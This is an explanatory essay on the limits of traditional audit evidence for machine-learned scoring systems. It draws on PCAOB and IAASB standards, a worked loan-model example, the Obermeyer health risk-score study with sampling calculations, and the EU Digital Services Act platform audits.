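# Why traditional audit evidence falls short for algorithmic decision-making systems

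## How auditors gather evidence and what a learned model changes

In an audit, an independent auditor compares some part of an organisation's work with stated criteria and gives an opinion on how well the two agree. The organisation is called the auditee. A financial audit, the most familiar kind, compares a company's accounts with accounting rules. In recent years auditors, regulators and researchers have also begun to audit software that scores people to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, extra medical care or a visit from a welfare investigator. Much of this software uses machine learning, so its decision rule comes from patterns in past data rather than from a person who wrote it. Those who audit it often borrow from financial auditing, which has detailed written rules on what counts as evidence. The profession developed those rules for processes that follow written instructions,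 and they only partly apply to a learned model.

### Criteria and evidence

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for auditing listed companies. Many other countries adopt or adapt the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). The two sets differ more in wording than in concepts.

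Auditors need criteria first, because evidence cannot show whether a process works as it should until someone has stated what it should do. Part of a financial audit examines a company's controls, which are steps that prevent or catch errors, such as a required signature. The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard for auditing controls over financial reporting, requires the auditor to judge these controls against the same recognised framework that management uses for its yearly evaluation. The auditor seeks reasonable assurance, which is less than certainty.

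The PCAOB's *AS 1105* defines audit evidence as all the information an auditor uses to reach the conclusions behind the audit opinion, including information that contradicts management as well as information that supports it. The evidence must be sufficient (there is enough of it) and appropriate (it is relevant and reliable). Relevance depends on whether a test directly addresses the point at issue, when the auditor performs it, and whether the information is detailed enough. Reliability depends largely on the source. Evidence from a knowledgeable outsider is generally more reliable than evidence from inside the company, and evidence auditors obtain directly is generally more reliable than evidence they obtain through others.

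Good evidence reduces the need for corroboration, but the PCAOB adds that more evidence of the same type "cannot compensate for the poor quality of that evidence". The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK regulator, similarly advises in its version of ISA 330 that extending a procedure helps only if the procedure is relevant to the risk in question. Both points matter for algorithms because an auditor can easily collect thousands of records that have nothing to do with the fault.

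The IAASB is revising the international standards on audit evidence. It published drafts of ISA 330, ISA 500 and ISA 520 on 5 August 2026 (IAASB, 2026) and aims to issue the final versions in the fourth quarter of 2027, according to a work plan updated in March (IAASB, 2026). *Audit evidence & Risk response* (2026), from New Zealand's External Reporting Board (XRB), summarises the changes. Auditors would have to evaluate the relevance and reliability of information, where the present text asks them only to consider it, and the drafts list attributes of reliable information such as accuracy, completeness and absence of bias. These attributes apply to the information an auditor relies on, not to whether a model treats people fairly. The IAASB also decided against rules for particular technologies. Its *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) describes general principles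 as the best way to keep standards relevant while technology changes quickly. Auditors will therefore still have to work out what those principles require for a learned model.

### The techniques, applied to one invoice

Suppose a company has a written rule for paying its suppliers. The software pays an invoice only if it matches a purchase order and a delivery record, and a manager must also approve any invoice above €10,000. The auditor wants to know whether the company followed this rule throughout the year.

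Inquiry, the easiest method, means asking people who know the process. The accounts clerk, for example, might explain that large invoices always go to the manager. But the clerk may be mistaken, or may describe the procedure as it ought to be, and under PCAOB standards inquiry alone is never enough to support a conclusion that a control is effective. With observation, the auditor goes further and watches the clerk send a €14,000 invoice to the manager for approval. This provides evidence about only one afternoon, and people may follow a procedure more carefully when an auditor is watching.

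In an inspection, the auditor opens the file for an invoice paid in March and looks for the manager's approval. The record exists whether or not anyone was watching in March, but its value as evidence depends on how hard it would have been to alter or backdate. In re-performance, the auditor repeats the control independently, comparing quantities and prices across the invoice, purchase order and delivery record without looking at the software's result. The auditor then checks whether the two results agree. In AS 2201, the PCAOB ranks the four techniques by the evidence they ordinarily produce, from inquiry as the weakest through observation and inspection to re-performance as the strongest.

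Auditors use the techniques to answer two questions about a control. To assess its design, they ask whether the rule would prevent the errors that matter if everyone followed it. To assess its operation, they ask whether people and software did follow it. A rule that a manager must approve every invoice above €10,000 is badly designed if most fraudulent invoices are for €9,000, even if everyone follows it. An auditor can settle much of the design question for this rule by reading and thinking.

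A walkthrough combines several techniques on a single transaction. The auditor picks one invoice and follows it from the supplier's email, through matching, approval and payment, to the entry in the ledger, using the same documents and software as the staff. At each important step, the auditor asks the people involved what the procedure requires of them. The PCAOB considers this frequently the most effective way to understand a process and find where a control is missing. It also recommends asking about other types of transaction, such as those where a delivery arrives incomplete. How much the auditor can infer about other invoices from the one traced depends on how similar they are.

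To learn how often the control failed over the year, the auditor needs more than one invoice. The PCAOB's *AS 2315* describes audit sampling as applying a procedure to fewer than all the items in a population to evaluate some characteristic of the whole. Every item should have a chance of selection. Before looking at the sample, the auditor sets a tolerable deviation rate, the highest failure rate at which the auditor could still rely on the control as planned. An invoice of €14,000 with no approval on file is a deviation. If the auditor draws 60 invoices and finds no deviations, the result supports a tolerable rate of 5 percent, according to the PCAOB's illustration.

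Two kinds of risk remain. Sampling risk is the possibility that the chosen items are unlike the rest. For example, all 60 invoices may carry an approval even though one in ten of the others does not. A larger sample makes this less likely, and testing every invoice removes the risk. Nonsampling risk covers all the other ways of reaching a wrong conclusion, such as choosing a procedure that cannot reveal the fault or failing to recognise an error. Suppose a clerk has invented a supplier and forged the delivery records. An auditor who checks the whole year's invoices for the manager's approval could find every approval in place and still miss the fraud. The PCAOB gives a similar example in the wording of AS 2315 that applies until 15 December 2026, where asking customers to confirm the debts on a company's books will not reveal debts that the company never recorded. The international standards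 make the same distinction, and the FRC's *ISA (UK) 530 (Updated September 2025)* (2025) lists inappropriate procedures and misread evidence as examples of non-sampling risk.

Computers have made sampling risk easier to avoid. In a 2024 notice from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules*, the PCAOB reported that auditors sometimes use software to analyse every transaction in an account. The PCAOB says its amendments on this kind of analysis apply to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. The amendments do not specifically address the use of artificial intelligence in audits. Testing every transaction does not reduce nonsampling risk, because a procedure that looks for the wrong thing will miss the actual problem in every item.

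### Why auditors test an automated control once

The manager in the example may be ill, in a hurry or on holiday, so the auditor tests approvals from different parts of the year. The software that matches invoices with purchase orders works the same way every day, so auditors commonly test an automated control like this on very few items, sometimes one for each type of case. They then rely on it for as long as they have evidence that nobody has changed it.

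The FRC bases its reasoning on the "inherent consistency of IT processing". Once the auditor has established that an automated control works as intended, the FRC expects the control to keep doing so unless someone changes the application or the permanent data it uses. *ASA 315 Appendix 5* (2021), from Australia's Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (AUASB), mentions a related benefit, which is that information technology lets an organisation "consistently apply predefined business rules" to large volumes of transactions. "Predefined" describes the invoice software accurately, because somebody decided what a match was before the first invoice arrived.

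An auditor who relies on a single test then depends on the IT general controls, which govern who has access to the software, who may change it, and how the organisation runs it from day to day. The PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 12*, whose text on this subject is now in an appendix to AS 2110, lists the risks that the auditor should understand, including unauthorised changes to programs or master data and failure to make necessary changes. If any programmer could switch off the matching step in June without being noticed, a successful test in February would be little evidence that the step was still working in December.

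AS 2201 allows auditors to carry the result of a test from one year to the next, a strategy that the PCAOB calls benchmarking. The auditor first tests the automated control to establish a baseline. The following year, the auditor tests the general controls again and verifies that the automated control has not changed since the baseline, for instance from a reliable record of when the company last compiled the program. If both checks succeed, the auditor may conclude, without repeating the original test, that the control still works. The PCAOB justifies this on the grounds that fully automated controls are "generally not subject to breakdowns due to human failure". The strategy best suits stable programs, especially purchased software whose source code the customer cannot alter.

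The PCAOB attaches two qualifications that matter for learned models. First, an automated control may depend on tables and parameters outside the program, so software that calculates interest correctly will still produce wrong amounts if its rate table is corrupted. Second, an unchanged control can stop working because the data around it have changed. In the PCAOB's example, a control designed for a file with only positive amounts fails once someone begins to enter credits as negative amounts. For this and other reasons, the auditor has to establish a new baseline from time to time.

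### How a learned model is made

A bank that wants to automate its lending could write rules, as in the invoice procedure. One rule might be to refuse anyone who has missed a payment in the past year. The bank could also train a model, which involves quite different steps.

The bank begins with training data, a record of past cases, say 50,000 loans. For each loan, it knows facts from the application, such as the borrower's ratio of debt to income, the number of recently missed payments and the years in the current job. It also knows how the loan turned out. The developers must express that outcome as a target variable, the recorded quantity the model will learn to predict. They might choose "missed three payments in a row within two years". The choice matters because the bank may care about its profit or about whether customers can afford their debts, and missed payments are only a stand-in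 for either. The data also contain no outcomes for applicants the bank turned away.

Next comes fitting. The developers choose a general form for the decision rule and leave its numbers, called weights, open. One of the simplest forms is logistic regression, which first adds up the weighted facts about an applicant:

z = −2 + 3 × (debt-to-income ratio) + 0.8 × (missed payments) − 0.1 × (years in job)

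and then converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

A fitting program produced the four numbers in the first line; no loan officer chose them. The program starts from arbitrary values, computes a score for every past loan and compares the scores with what happened. The penalty is −log(score) for a loan that went bad and −log(1 − score) for one that the borrower repaid, so a confident wrong prediction gets a large penalty and a confident right one almost none. The program adjusts the weights until the total penalty over all the loans is as small as it can make it. Developers usually hold back part of the data during fitting, then use it to check how well the model predicts loans that were not used to fit it.

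For an applicant whose debts are 40 percent of income, who has missed one payment and has been in the same job for ten years, the sum is −2 + 1.2 + 0.8 − 1.0 = −1, which gives a score of about 0.27. If the model is accurate, roughly 27 in 100 applicants with this score would fail to repay. To turn the score into a decision, the bank needs a threshold, the score above which the system takes an action, in this case refusing the loan. The applicant would get the loan with a threshold of 0.30 but not with a threshold of 0.25, even though the model is the same. The bank's managers set the threshold according to how many bad loans they will tolerate in exchange for more business, and they can change it at any time.

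Economic conditions and customers change, so many organisations repeat the fitting at intervals with newer data, which is called retraining. Suppose that after a year in which many long-serving employees lost their jobs, the weight on years in the job shrinks from 0.1 to 0.04 and, for simplicity, the others stay the same. The sum for the same applicant is now −0.4 and the score about 0.40. At a threshold of 0.30 the bank refuses the loan, although nobody has edited the program or rewritten the lending policy.

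Many models in use are far more complicated than one with four weights. Some add together the results of hundreds of decision trees, and others are neural networks with millions of weights. The steps of fitting, scoring, thresholding and retraining remain the same, but a person can no longer work out the rule by reading the numbers.

### What the techniques take for granted

The loan model gives the same applicant the same score every time, as long as its weights, its inputs and the surrounding software stay fixed. Some systems, such as chatbots, deliberately add randomness to their outputs, but a scoring model normally does not. In the narrow sense of repeating its results, the loan model fits the FRC's argument from consistency as well as the invoice software does, and better than a tired loan officer does. An auditor with access to the model can re-perform any score exactly, but auditing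 it is still difficult because of three assumptions that the audit techniques make about the process under test, none of which has much to do with randomness.

*A failure can be recognised in a single item.* The auditor can tell from the file and the rule alone that the €14,000 invoice without an approval is a deviation. The PCAOB points out that a payment without evidence of approval may still be proper, but it counts as a deviation either way. For sampling to work, the auditor has to define a deviation beforehand, as the FRC also advises. Now suppose the bank lends to the applicant with the score of 0.27, who then stops paying. The score was not necessarily wrong, since it meant a risk of about one in four, and some such borrowers will default. A repaid loan would not prove the score right either. This kind of error appears only in a group. If 40 out of 100 borrowers with scores near 0.27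 default, the model underestimates their risk, even though the auditor could inspect each file, re-perform each score and find every calculation correct.

Checking individual loan files still reveals some faults. If a clerk typed in the wrong income or the system applied last year's threshold, ordinary audit techniques will find the error, because it is a departure from the procedure. But a model can predict badly, overall or for one group of applicants, without any departure from the procedure. In the terms of AS 2315, the risk of missing such a fault is nonsampling risk, which a larger sample of loan files does not reduce.

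In a traditional control, the written description determines the behaviour. Someone who has read the invoice rule can predict what should happen to any invoice, including one that nobody has sent yet, so an auditor can judge the control's design from documents before looking at a single payment. The documents for a loan model might list its inputs, the years of its training data, the type of model and the names of those who approved it. Even if all of that were true and complete, a reader couldn't tell whether the applicant with ten years in the same job gets a loan, because that depends on the model's weights, which were learned from the data.

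The strength of this objection depends on the model. The four weights and the threshold fully describe the bank's rule, so auditing such a simple model is not far from auditing an invoice. With a neural network, the auditor can obtain every weight and still have to run the model to discover what it does. Even with the simple model, the auditor cannot judge the design from the formula alone, because it does not show whether the weights predict missed payments accurately or whether missed payments were the right thing to predict. The PCAOB considers a walkthrough that includes inquiry, observation and inspection ordinarily enough to evaluate a control's design. For a learned model, the auditor also needs measurements of how its predictions compare with outcomes.

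Benchmarking assumes that a control will keep behaving as it did when it was tested. IT general controls protect that assumption for the invoice software, but only in part for a loan model. Good records will show that the bank retrained the model in September, who authorised it, and when someone moved the threshold, but they do not show which applicants now get a different answer. Each retraining in effect gives the auditor a new rule to test, even though the program that computes the scores has not changed. An auditor who follows the PCAOB's remark about tables and parameters will treat the weights as part of the control, so a baseline from last year is of little use if the bank retrains every month.

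The opposite problem arises when nobody changes the model. Its scores stay repeatable while the people who apply for loans change, for example because the bank opens branches in another region or unemployment rises. This difference between the data developers used to train or test a model and the data it processes in use is called distribution shift. The PCAOB's control that failed on negative amounts had a similar but smaller problem, though a negative sign is visible in the file, whereas a change in the relation between years in a job and the risk of default is not. Access and program-change controls would not detect the shift, because the program has not changed. To decide when the old test is no longer valid, the auditor would need recent data on who is applying and, later, on who has repaid.

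## Sampling decisions: a health-care risk score that was wrong across a whole population

In the 2010s, many American hospitals and insurers used commercial software to help decide which patients should get extra care. Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied one of the most widely used of these products. They found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score, so hospitals that relied on the score gave extra care to some white patients ahead of sicker Black patients. The study gives no evidence that the software miscalculated any score. The fault was in the target variable, the quantity the software was built to predict, and an auditor who sampled individual decisions would have had no reason to object to any of them.

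### Cost as a stand-in for illness

The extra care came from "high-risk care management" programmes, which gave patients with complicated needs dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places were expensive, so hospitals wanted to give them to the patients who would benefit most, and assumed that these were the patients with the greatest needs. Obermeyer and colleagues cite industry estimates that tools of this kind scored about 200 million people a year.

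The software used each patient's insurance claims from the past year, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, to predict their total medical spending in the coming year. It did not use race. At the hospital in the study, patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically marked for enrolment. Other patients above the 55th percentile were referred to their primary care doctor, who received further information and considered whether to enrol them.

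Outside researchers can rarely examine a commercial product closely, but this team had the inputs, the scores, the target variable and the patients' medical records. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, or about 100,000 patient-years (one patient in one calendar year). The team took Black and white patients with equal scores and compared what happened to them in the year that the score was meant to predict. In this sense a score is unbiased if

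E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white]

where R is the score, Y is some outcome, and E is the average outcome among patients of that group with that score. Whether the equation held depended on the outcome the team put in for Y.

| Outcome | Score level | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical costs | Median | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Medical costs | Top 5 percent | $35,541 | $34,059 |
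| Active chronic conditions | 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The two groups' costs were within about 4 percent of each other, but at the threshold for automatic enrolment Black patients had 26 percent more chronic conditions. A condition is counted only if a doctor has diagnosed it, so the team also looked at blood pressure readings and laboratory tests. These showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia at equal scores.

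The two results are consistent because Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year than that of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, and the researchers suggest other causes for the gap, such as difficulty getting to appointments, mistrust of the health system and differences in how doctors treat Black patients. Whatever the causes, a model that predicts spending accurately will underestimate how ill Black patients are.

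To estimate how the gap affected selection, the team simulated a score without it. They replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those marked for automatic enrolment from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a real model has to predict, so a better model would probably raise the share by less.

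The team's other experiment gives a more modest estimate. They trained three new models on two-thirds of the data, changing only the target variable, and tested them on the remaining third. When the target was total cost, Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk 3 percent. Their share was 21.0 percent when the target was avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) and 26.7 percent when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The tradeoff was that patients selected by predicted illness accounted for 12.1 percent of all costs, compared with 16.5 percent for those selected by predicted cost.

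Doctors corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black, compared with the 18.3 percent expected if the hospital had filled the same places at random from patients with similar scores.

The researchers then contacted the developer, which repeated the analysis on its own national data from 3,695,943 patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients in these data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. When the researchers and the developer changed the target to a combination of predicted health and predicted cost, and kept the rest of the model the same, the excess fell 84 percent, to 7,758. This is good evidence that the target variable had caused most of the gap.

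### What a sample of files would have shown

Suppose the hospital had asked an auditor to test the score in 2014. The specification would have been to predict next year's spending from last year's claims, leave out race, and put forward everyone above the 97th percentile. The auditor would have drawn a sample of patients, recomputed each score from the claims, and checked that the hospital applied the threshold.

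Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015), in *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, asked six large accounting firms how they choose sample sizes. The firms' usual settings for testing a control give samples of 22 to 59 items, and they generally plan to find no deviations. They sample automated controls less often than manual ones, so 59 files would be a generous test of this software.

The figure of 59 comes from a short calculation. If 5 percent of all scores deviated from the specification, a random file would be correct with probability 0.95, and n random files would all be correct with probability 0.95^n. An auditor who wants 95 percent confidence needs this to be no more than 0.05:

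0.95^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

After testing 59 files and finding no deviations, the auditor can conclude that fewer than 5 percent of the scores depart from the specification. That conclusion would have been true in this case, but the hospital could not have used it to judge whether the programme was reaching its sickest patients.

Reading the sampled files more carefully would hardly have helped. The auditor might have found a Black patient with five chronic conditions and a score just under the threshold, but some white patients with five conditions also scored below it, so the auditor could not tell from a single file that this happened more often to one group.

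A more ambitious auditor who compared the predictions with outcomes, as anyone testing a learned model should, could still have missed the problem. The natural outcome to use is the one the model was trained to predict, which was cost, and the score passed that test for both groups. The Society of Actuaries used a similar test when it evaluated ten of the most widely used products, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost.

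An impact ratio, which compares selection rates, would have been misleading here. Black patients accounted for 11.9 percent of the patient-years but 17.7 percent of those above the automatic threshold. If 3 percent of all patient-years were above it, the rates were roughly 4.5 percent for Black patients and 2.8 percent for white patients, so the score seemed to favour Black patients. But they were under-selected relative to how ill they were, and the auditor could discover this only by linking the scores to medical records and comparing patients with equal scores.

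Obermeyer and colleagues accept that the developer's choice to predict cost seemed reasonable. The programmes existed partly to save money, and the patients with the highest future costs might well be the ones who gain most from help. But the researchers point out that care management reduces only some costs. It mainly prevents the crises that put people in hospital, and it increases spending on primary care. That is a reason to predict avoidable costs or chronic conditions instead, and these two targets lead to noticeably different selections of patients. An auditor cannot determine the right target from the data alone, because it depends on what the hospital wants the programme to achieve. The auditor therefore needs the hospital to state that aim in measurable terms, and has to test the score against both the aim and the developer's specification.

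The same kind of fault can arise wherever an organisation records one thing and cares about another. Obermeyer and colleagues mention policing models that predict recorded crime, which partly reflects where the police look, and hiring models that predict supervisors' ratings, which can carry the supervisors' prejudices. In each case the target may be accurate as a record. An auditor who traces a supervisor's rating back to the original form will find that it matches.

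### How many files a comparison needs

Even an auditor who knew which groups and outcome to compare would learn little from 59 files. At this hospital, a random sample of that size would include about seven Black patients, and only about two patients of any race who scored above the automatic threshold.

A sample can miss smaller groups entirely. If a group makes up 2 percent of cases, 59 random files contain an average of 59 × 0.02 = 1.2 members. The chance that they contain none is 0.98^59, or about 30 percent. The auditor would have to draw 149 files to be 95 percent sure of seeing at least one member.

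Comparing two groups takes far more. Suppose a system selects 50 percent of one group and 40 percent of another. The auditor wants an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference (the power of the test), and accepts a 5 percent chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The usual approximation for the number of cases in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

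where p₁ and p₂ are the selection rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal distribution that correspond to the 5 percent and 80 percent levels. This gives 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01, or about 384. Other versions of the formula give slightly higher numbers, so roughly 390 cases per group is a sensible target. For a difference of 5 percentage points, between 50 and 45 percent, the requirement rises to about 1,560 per group.

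Random sampling is a slow way to collect enough cases from a small group. If the group is 2 percent of the population, an auditor has to draw about 10,000 files to find about 200 of its members, which is enough only because the larger group supplies so many cases. Deliberately drawing 390 files from each group requires only 780. Auditors already do something similar when they divide transactions into groups with a common characteristic and sample each separately, which the PCAOB permits as a way to reduce sample sizes. To do this with people, the auditor needs to know which group each person belongs to. The risk score did not use race, and the researchers could make their comparison only because the hospital had recorded the race patients reported.

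### Testing every case

Recomputing every score removes sampling risk. It also includes every member of every small group and gives group comparisons as much statistical power as the data allow. Obermeyer and colleagues studied all the eligible Black and white patients at the hospital.

But recomputing all 100,000 or so scores would have produced the same finding as recomputing 59, that they matched the specification. Nonsampling risk remained, because the auditor still had no criterion for a wrong decision. The developer is the best example, because it had data on millions of patients but confirmed the gap in illness only after the researchers showed it what to compare.

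Another limit is that records lack outcomes for people the system turned down. Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans at the bank from the earlier example. The model approves 700, of whom 70 default, and refuses 300. The bank can't tell how many of those 300 would have repaid, because refused applicants have no repayment history with it. The number could be anywhere from zero, if the model was right to refuse them all, to 300, if they were all good customers. Even reading all 1,000 files would not narrow that range.

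The PCAOB advises auditors looking for transactions missing from the books to sample from a source that includes them, such as shipping documents for unrecorded sales. There may be no such source for refused borrowers. The bank could look at how they repaid other lenders, although those who found no other lender would still be missing and the terms may have been different. It could also lend to a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse and see whether they repay. That gives much better evidence, but the bank has to accept some losses.

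The hospital study largely escaped this difficulty because patients who were not selected for the programme still saw doctors and had blood tests, so their health was recorded whatever their score. However, the records could not show how much those patients would have gained from joining, which is what the hospital ultimately wanted to know. The programme might also have improved the health of those who did join, which would have distorted the comparison between scores and later illness. The researchers ran several checks and ruled out a large effect of this kind within the year they measured. An auditor would need to run similar checks on any system that changes people's outcomes.

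### Research and rules since 2019

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) introduces a measure called AEq, based on how readily a model can learn from each group's data, and suggests using it to choose a target variable before deployment. Among high-risk patients, AEq differed between Black and white patients by 0.47 (95 percent confidence interval 0.36 to 0.52) when the target was total cost, but the difference was not statistically significant when the target was chronic conditions. The measure is less conclusive for lower-risk patients, among whom differences between the groups remained. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) uses the same case to study which inputs to choose when a model's target is only a stand-in for the outcome of interest.

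Developers still check cost predictions with a test that the old score would have passed. *Prediction of non emergent acute care utilization and cost among patients* (2024) describes models for people on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for those with low incomes. To check the cost predictions for bias, the researchers compared predicted and observed costs by race and ethnicity. They also compared error rates between groups for hospital and emergency visits, and repeated the analysis without race as an input. But all these outcomes record care that patients received, so the tests would not reveal untreated illness.

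Spending can be a faulty target even when the aim is to predict spending. Medicare, the public programme mainly for older people, pays private insurers according to how much patients with each diagnosis cost in its traditional plan. A proposed update for 2027 uses data from 2024, when spending on wound treatments called skin substitutes rose sharply. Penn LDI's *When a Resolved Billing Scandal Becomes Embedded in New Payment Policy* warns that the update would build this temporary spike into future payments, raising them for some diagnoses and lowering them for others.

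In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. Section 92.210 of the rule applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools". The law firm McDermott's guide, *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools*, explains that this covers tools that help determine eligibility or recommend care, but not those for tasks such as scheduling. A score that selects patients for care management appears to be covered.

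AGORA's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* requires health-care organisations to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, sex, age or certain other characteristics. They must then make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each identified tool, according to the copy of the rule at CustomsMobile (2024). The old score used age and sex, so the duty to identify tools would have covered it. But a hospital that searched the inputs for race would have found nothing, and that duty does not mention the target variable. In a letter on the rule, HHS lists asking vendors about input variables and reading published research as reasonable efforts. A hospital is more likely to learn of a problem like this one from the research.

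A federal court struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity in October 2025, but HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026) confirms that the rest of the rule, including Section 92.210, remains in force.

Until July 2026, HHS regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act prohibited federally funded organisations from using criteria with a discriminatory effect, even if nobody intended it. HHS then removed that liability, following a similar rule from the Department of Justice (2025). It will still consider statistical disparities, together with other evidence, when it investigates whether discrimination was intentional. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* notes that the change applies only to Title VI, so section 92.210 remains in force, although that section's wording leaves unclear whether an unintended disparity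 counts as discrimination. An auditor who found the same gap in illness today could no longer use the Title VI regulations as the criterion for calling it a failure. The hospital's own stated aim of enrolling the patients with the greatest needs would be a stronger criterion.

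## Walkthroughs: the yearly audits of large online platforms in the EU

In a walkthrough, an auditor follows a single case instead of sampling many files. Since 2024, audit firms have published yearly reports on the largest online platforms in the EU, which use learned models to remove posts and choose what people see. Much of the work described in these reports resembles a walkthrough. The auditors question staff, inspect screens and settings, and check how the system handles chosen cases.

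### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's law on online platforms and search engines. Its strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10 percent of the population. The European Commission decides which services qualify. These include services run by Meta, Google and X, as well as TikTok, AliExpress and Booking.com (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

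Under Article 37, each company must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company meets obligations that range from handling complaints to explaining its recommender systems, the software that selects and ranks what each user sees. It also checks compliance with any voluntary codes the company has signed. To protect its independence, the auditor must not have sold the company other services in the past 12 months, must not charge a fee that depends on the result, and must step down after ten consecutive years (Zornetta, 2026, *Beyond Self-Reporting*).

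The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out the detailed rules. Its definition of audit evidence is close to the PCAOB's and expressly includes interviews and test results. The auditor needs reasonable assurance, as in a financial audit, but must reach it for each obligation separately. Each conclusion can be positive, positive with comments or negative, and one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. An auditor who cannot reach enough certainty has to explain why.

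The regulation distinguishes a test, meaning a measurement, experiment or other check, from a "substantive analytical procedure", in which the auditor infers compliance by assessing information. Auditors must use analytical procedures for every obligation and test the company's internal controls. They need to test compliance with an obligation directly only if they have reasonable doubts or consider a test necessary. The preamble, however, says that audits of algorithmic systems should include tests, for example to reproduce accuracy figures or run the system in a simulated environment. Because the article itself leaves the choice to the auditor, a firm with no doubts about a recommender system could approve it without running it.

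Lack of access is not the main obstacle, because the DSA requires the company to give the auditor data, explanations from staff and the use of its testing environments. This is considerably more than the ability to query a model and observe its outputs, which Diakopoulos (2026) describes in *Auditing AI Behavior* as the minimum for an audit.

### What the first auditors did

The first reports, published in late 2024, covered 19 services. EY audited ten of them, based on a count of the clients Zornetta names. Deloitte audited four and KPMG three, while X chose FTI Consulting and Wikipedia chose Holistic AI. Most of the firms followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work other than financial audits. To check the platforms' own transparency reports, most firms reviewed documents, conducted interviews and compared samples against internal data.

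*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares the published audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. One of the rules it examines gives users the right to change how a recommender system chooses content for them. For YouTube, the auditor EY tested the system's behaviour by changing the options and inspecting the recommendations before and after, although the report gives no measure of how much they changed. For Facebook and Instagram, EY inspected the service and found that the option was available and "directly and easily accessible", which doesn't show how the option affects the feed.

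KPMG could not determine whether the options on TikTok had altered the recommendations properly throughout the audit period, because it lacked "sufficient evidence to assess all the changes made to the recommender systems". A check on one day would not have been enough, since the systems kept changing.

The firms also used very different evidence for a rule that bans adverts based on profiling when a platform is reasonably certain that the user is a minor. EY wrote that it had "validated with reasonable accuracy" that YouTube sorts minors from adults, but it published neither the method nor an accuracy figure. For Meta, EY took "reasonable certainty" to mean the age the user had entered. If an auditor followed the account of a 15-year-old who gave her real age and saw no such adverts, the auditor would conclude that the control works. Under this definition, that conclusion would hold even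 if a 15-year-old who claimed to be 19 was shown them.

Solarova and colleagues read only the public versions, and the confidential annexes may contain more technical detail. Their criticism therefore applies more strongly to what the public can verify than to what the auditors did.

The table gives Zornetta's count of the conclusions for five of the services, leaving out obligations that did not apply.

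| Service | Compliant | Partly compliant | Not compliant | No verdict because of an investigation | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 47 | 5 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Instagram | 50 | 4 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| YouTube | 62 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TikTok | 53 | 11 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| X | 72 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 2 |

"Partly compliant" is not one of the regulation's categories, and it probably includes some negative conclusions. Solarova and colleagues write that TikTok received negative conclusions where KPMG admitted the limits of its evidence, while YouTube received positive ones on claims without published statistics. If they are right, a firm that is frank about its evidence can make its client look worse than a less careful firm would.

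### Why one traced case says little about the next

Imagine a platform that removes abusive posts with a program written by its staff:

1. If the post contains a word on the banned list, go to step 2. Otherwise, leave it up.
2. If the author has broken the rules before, remove the post. Otherwise, send it to a human reviewer.

The auditor reads the program and sees that a post can take three paths. She then traces one post and finds in the log that it contained a banned word, that its author had broken the rules before, and that the program removed it. This confirms that the program in use follows the written rule on that path. Because she has read the program, she also knows that every other post with a banned word by a repeat offender will take the same path. One trace therefore covers perhaps millions of posts, and two more cover the remaining paths.

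She can generalize from the trace to other cases only because she can read the rule. A large program is harder to cover, since 20 yes-or-no conditions can produce up to 2^20 paths, or about a million. But she can still read any of those paths and work out which posts will follow it.

Now suppose the platform replaces the program with a learned model that scores each post for abuse between 0 and 1, and removes posts that score above a threshold of 0.80. Two football fans write to friends who support the other team:

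- Post A: "We will destroy you on Sunday, lads." The model gives it 0.78, and it stays up.
- Post B: "We will destroy you on Sunday, boys." The model gives it 0.82, and the platform removes it.

Both posts are harmless, so the second decision is wrong. If the auditor traces post A, she sees the text arrive, the model return 0.78, and the software compare 0.78 with 0.80 and leave the post up. Every step works and the outcome is right. But she can't predict post B's score from this trace, because countless different models would give post A 0.78 and could give post B any score. The only rule she can read is the comparison with 0.80, which the software applies after the model has assessed the text.

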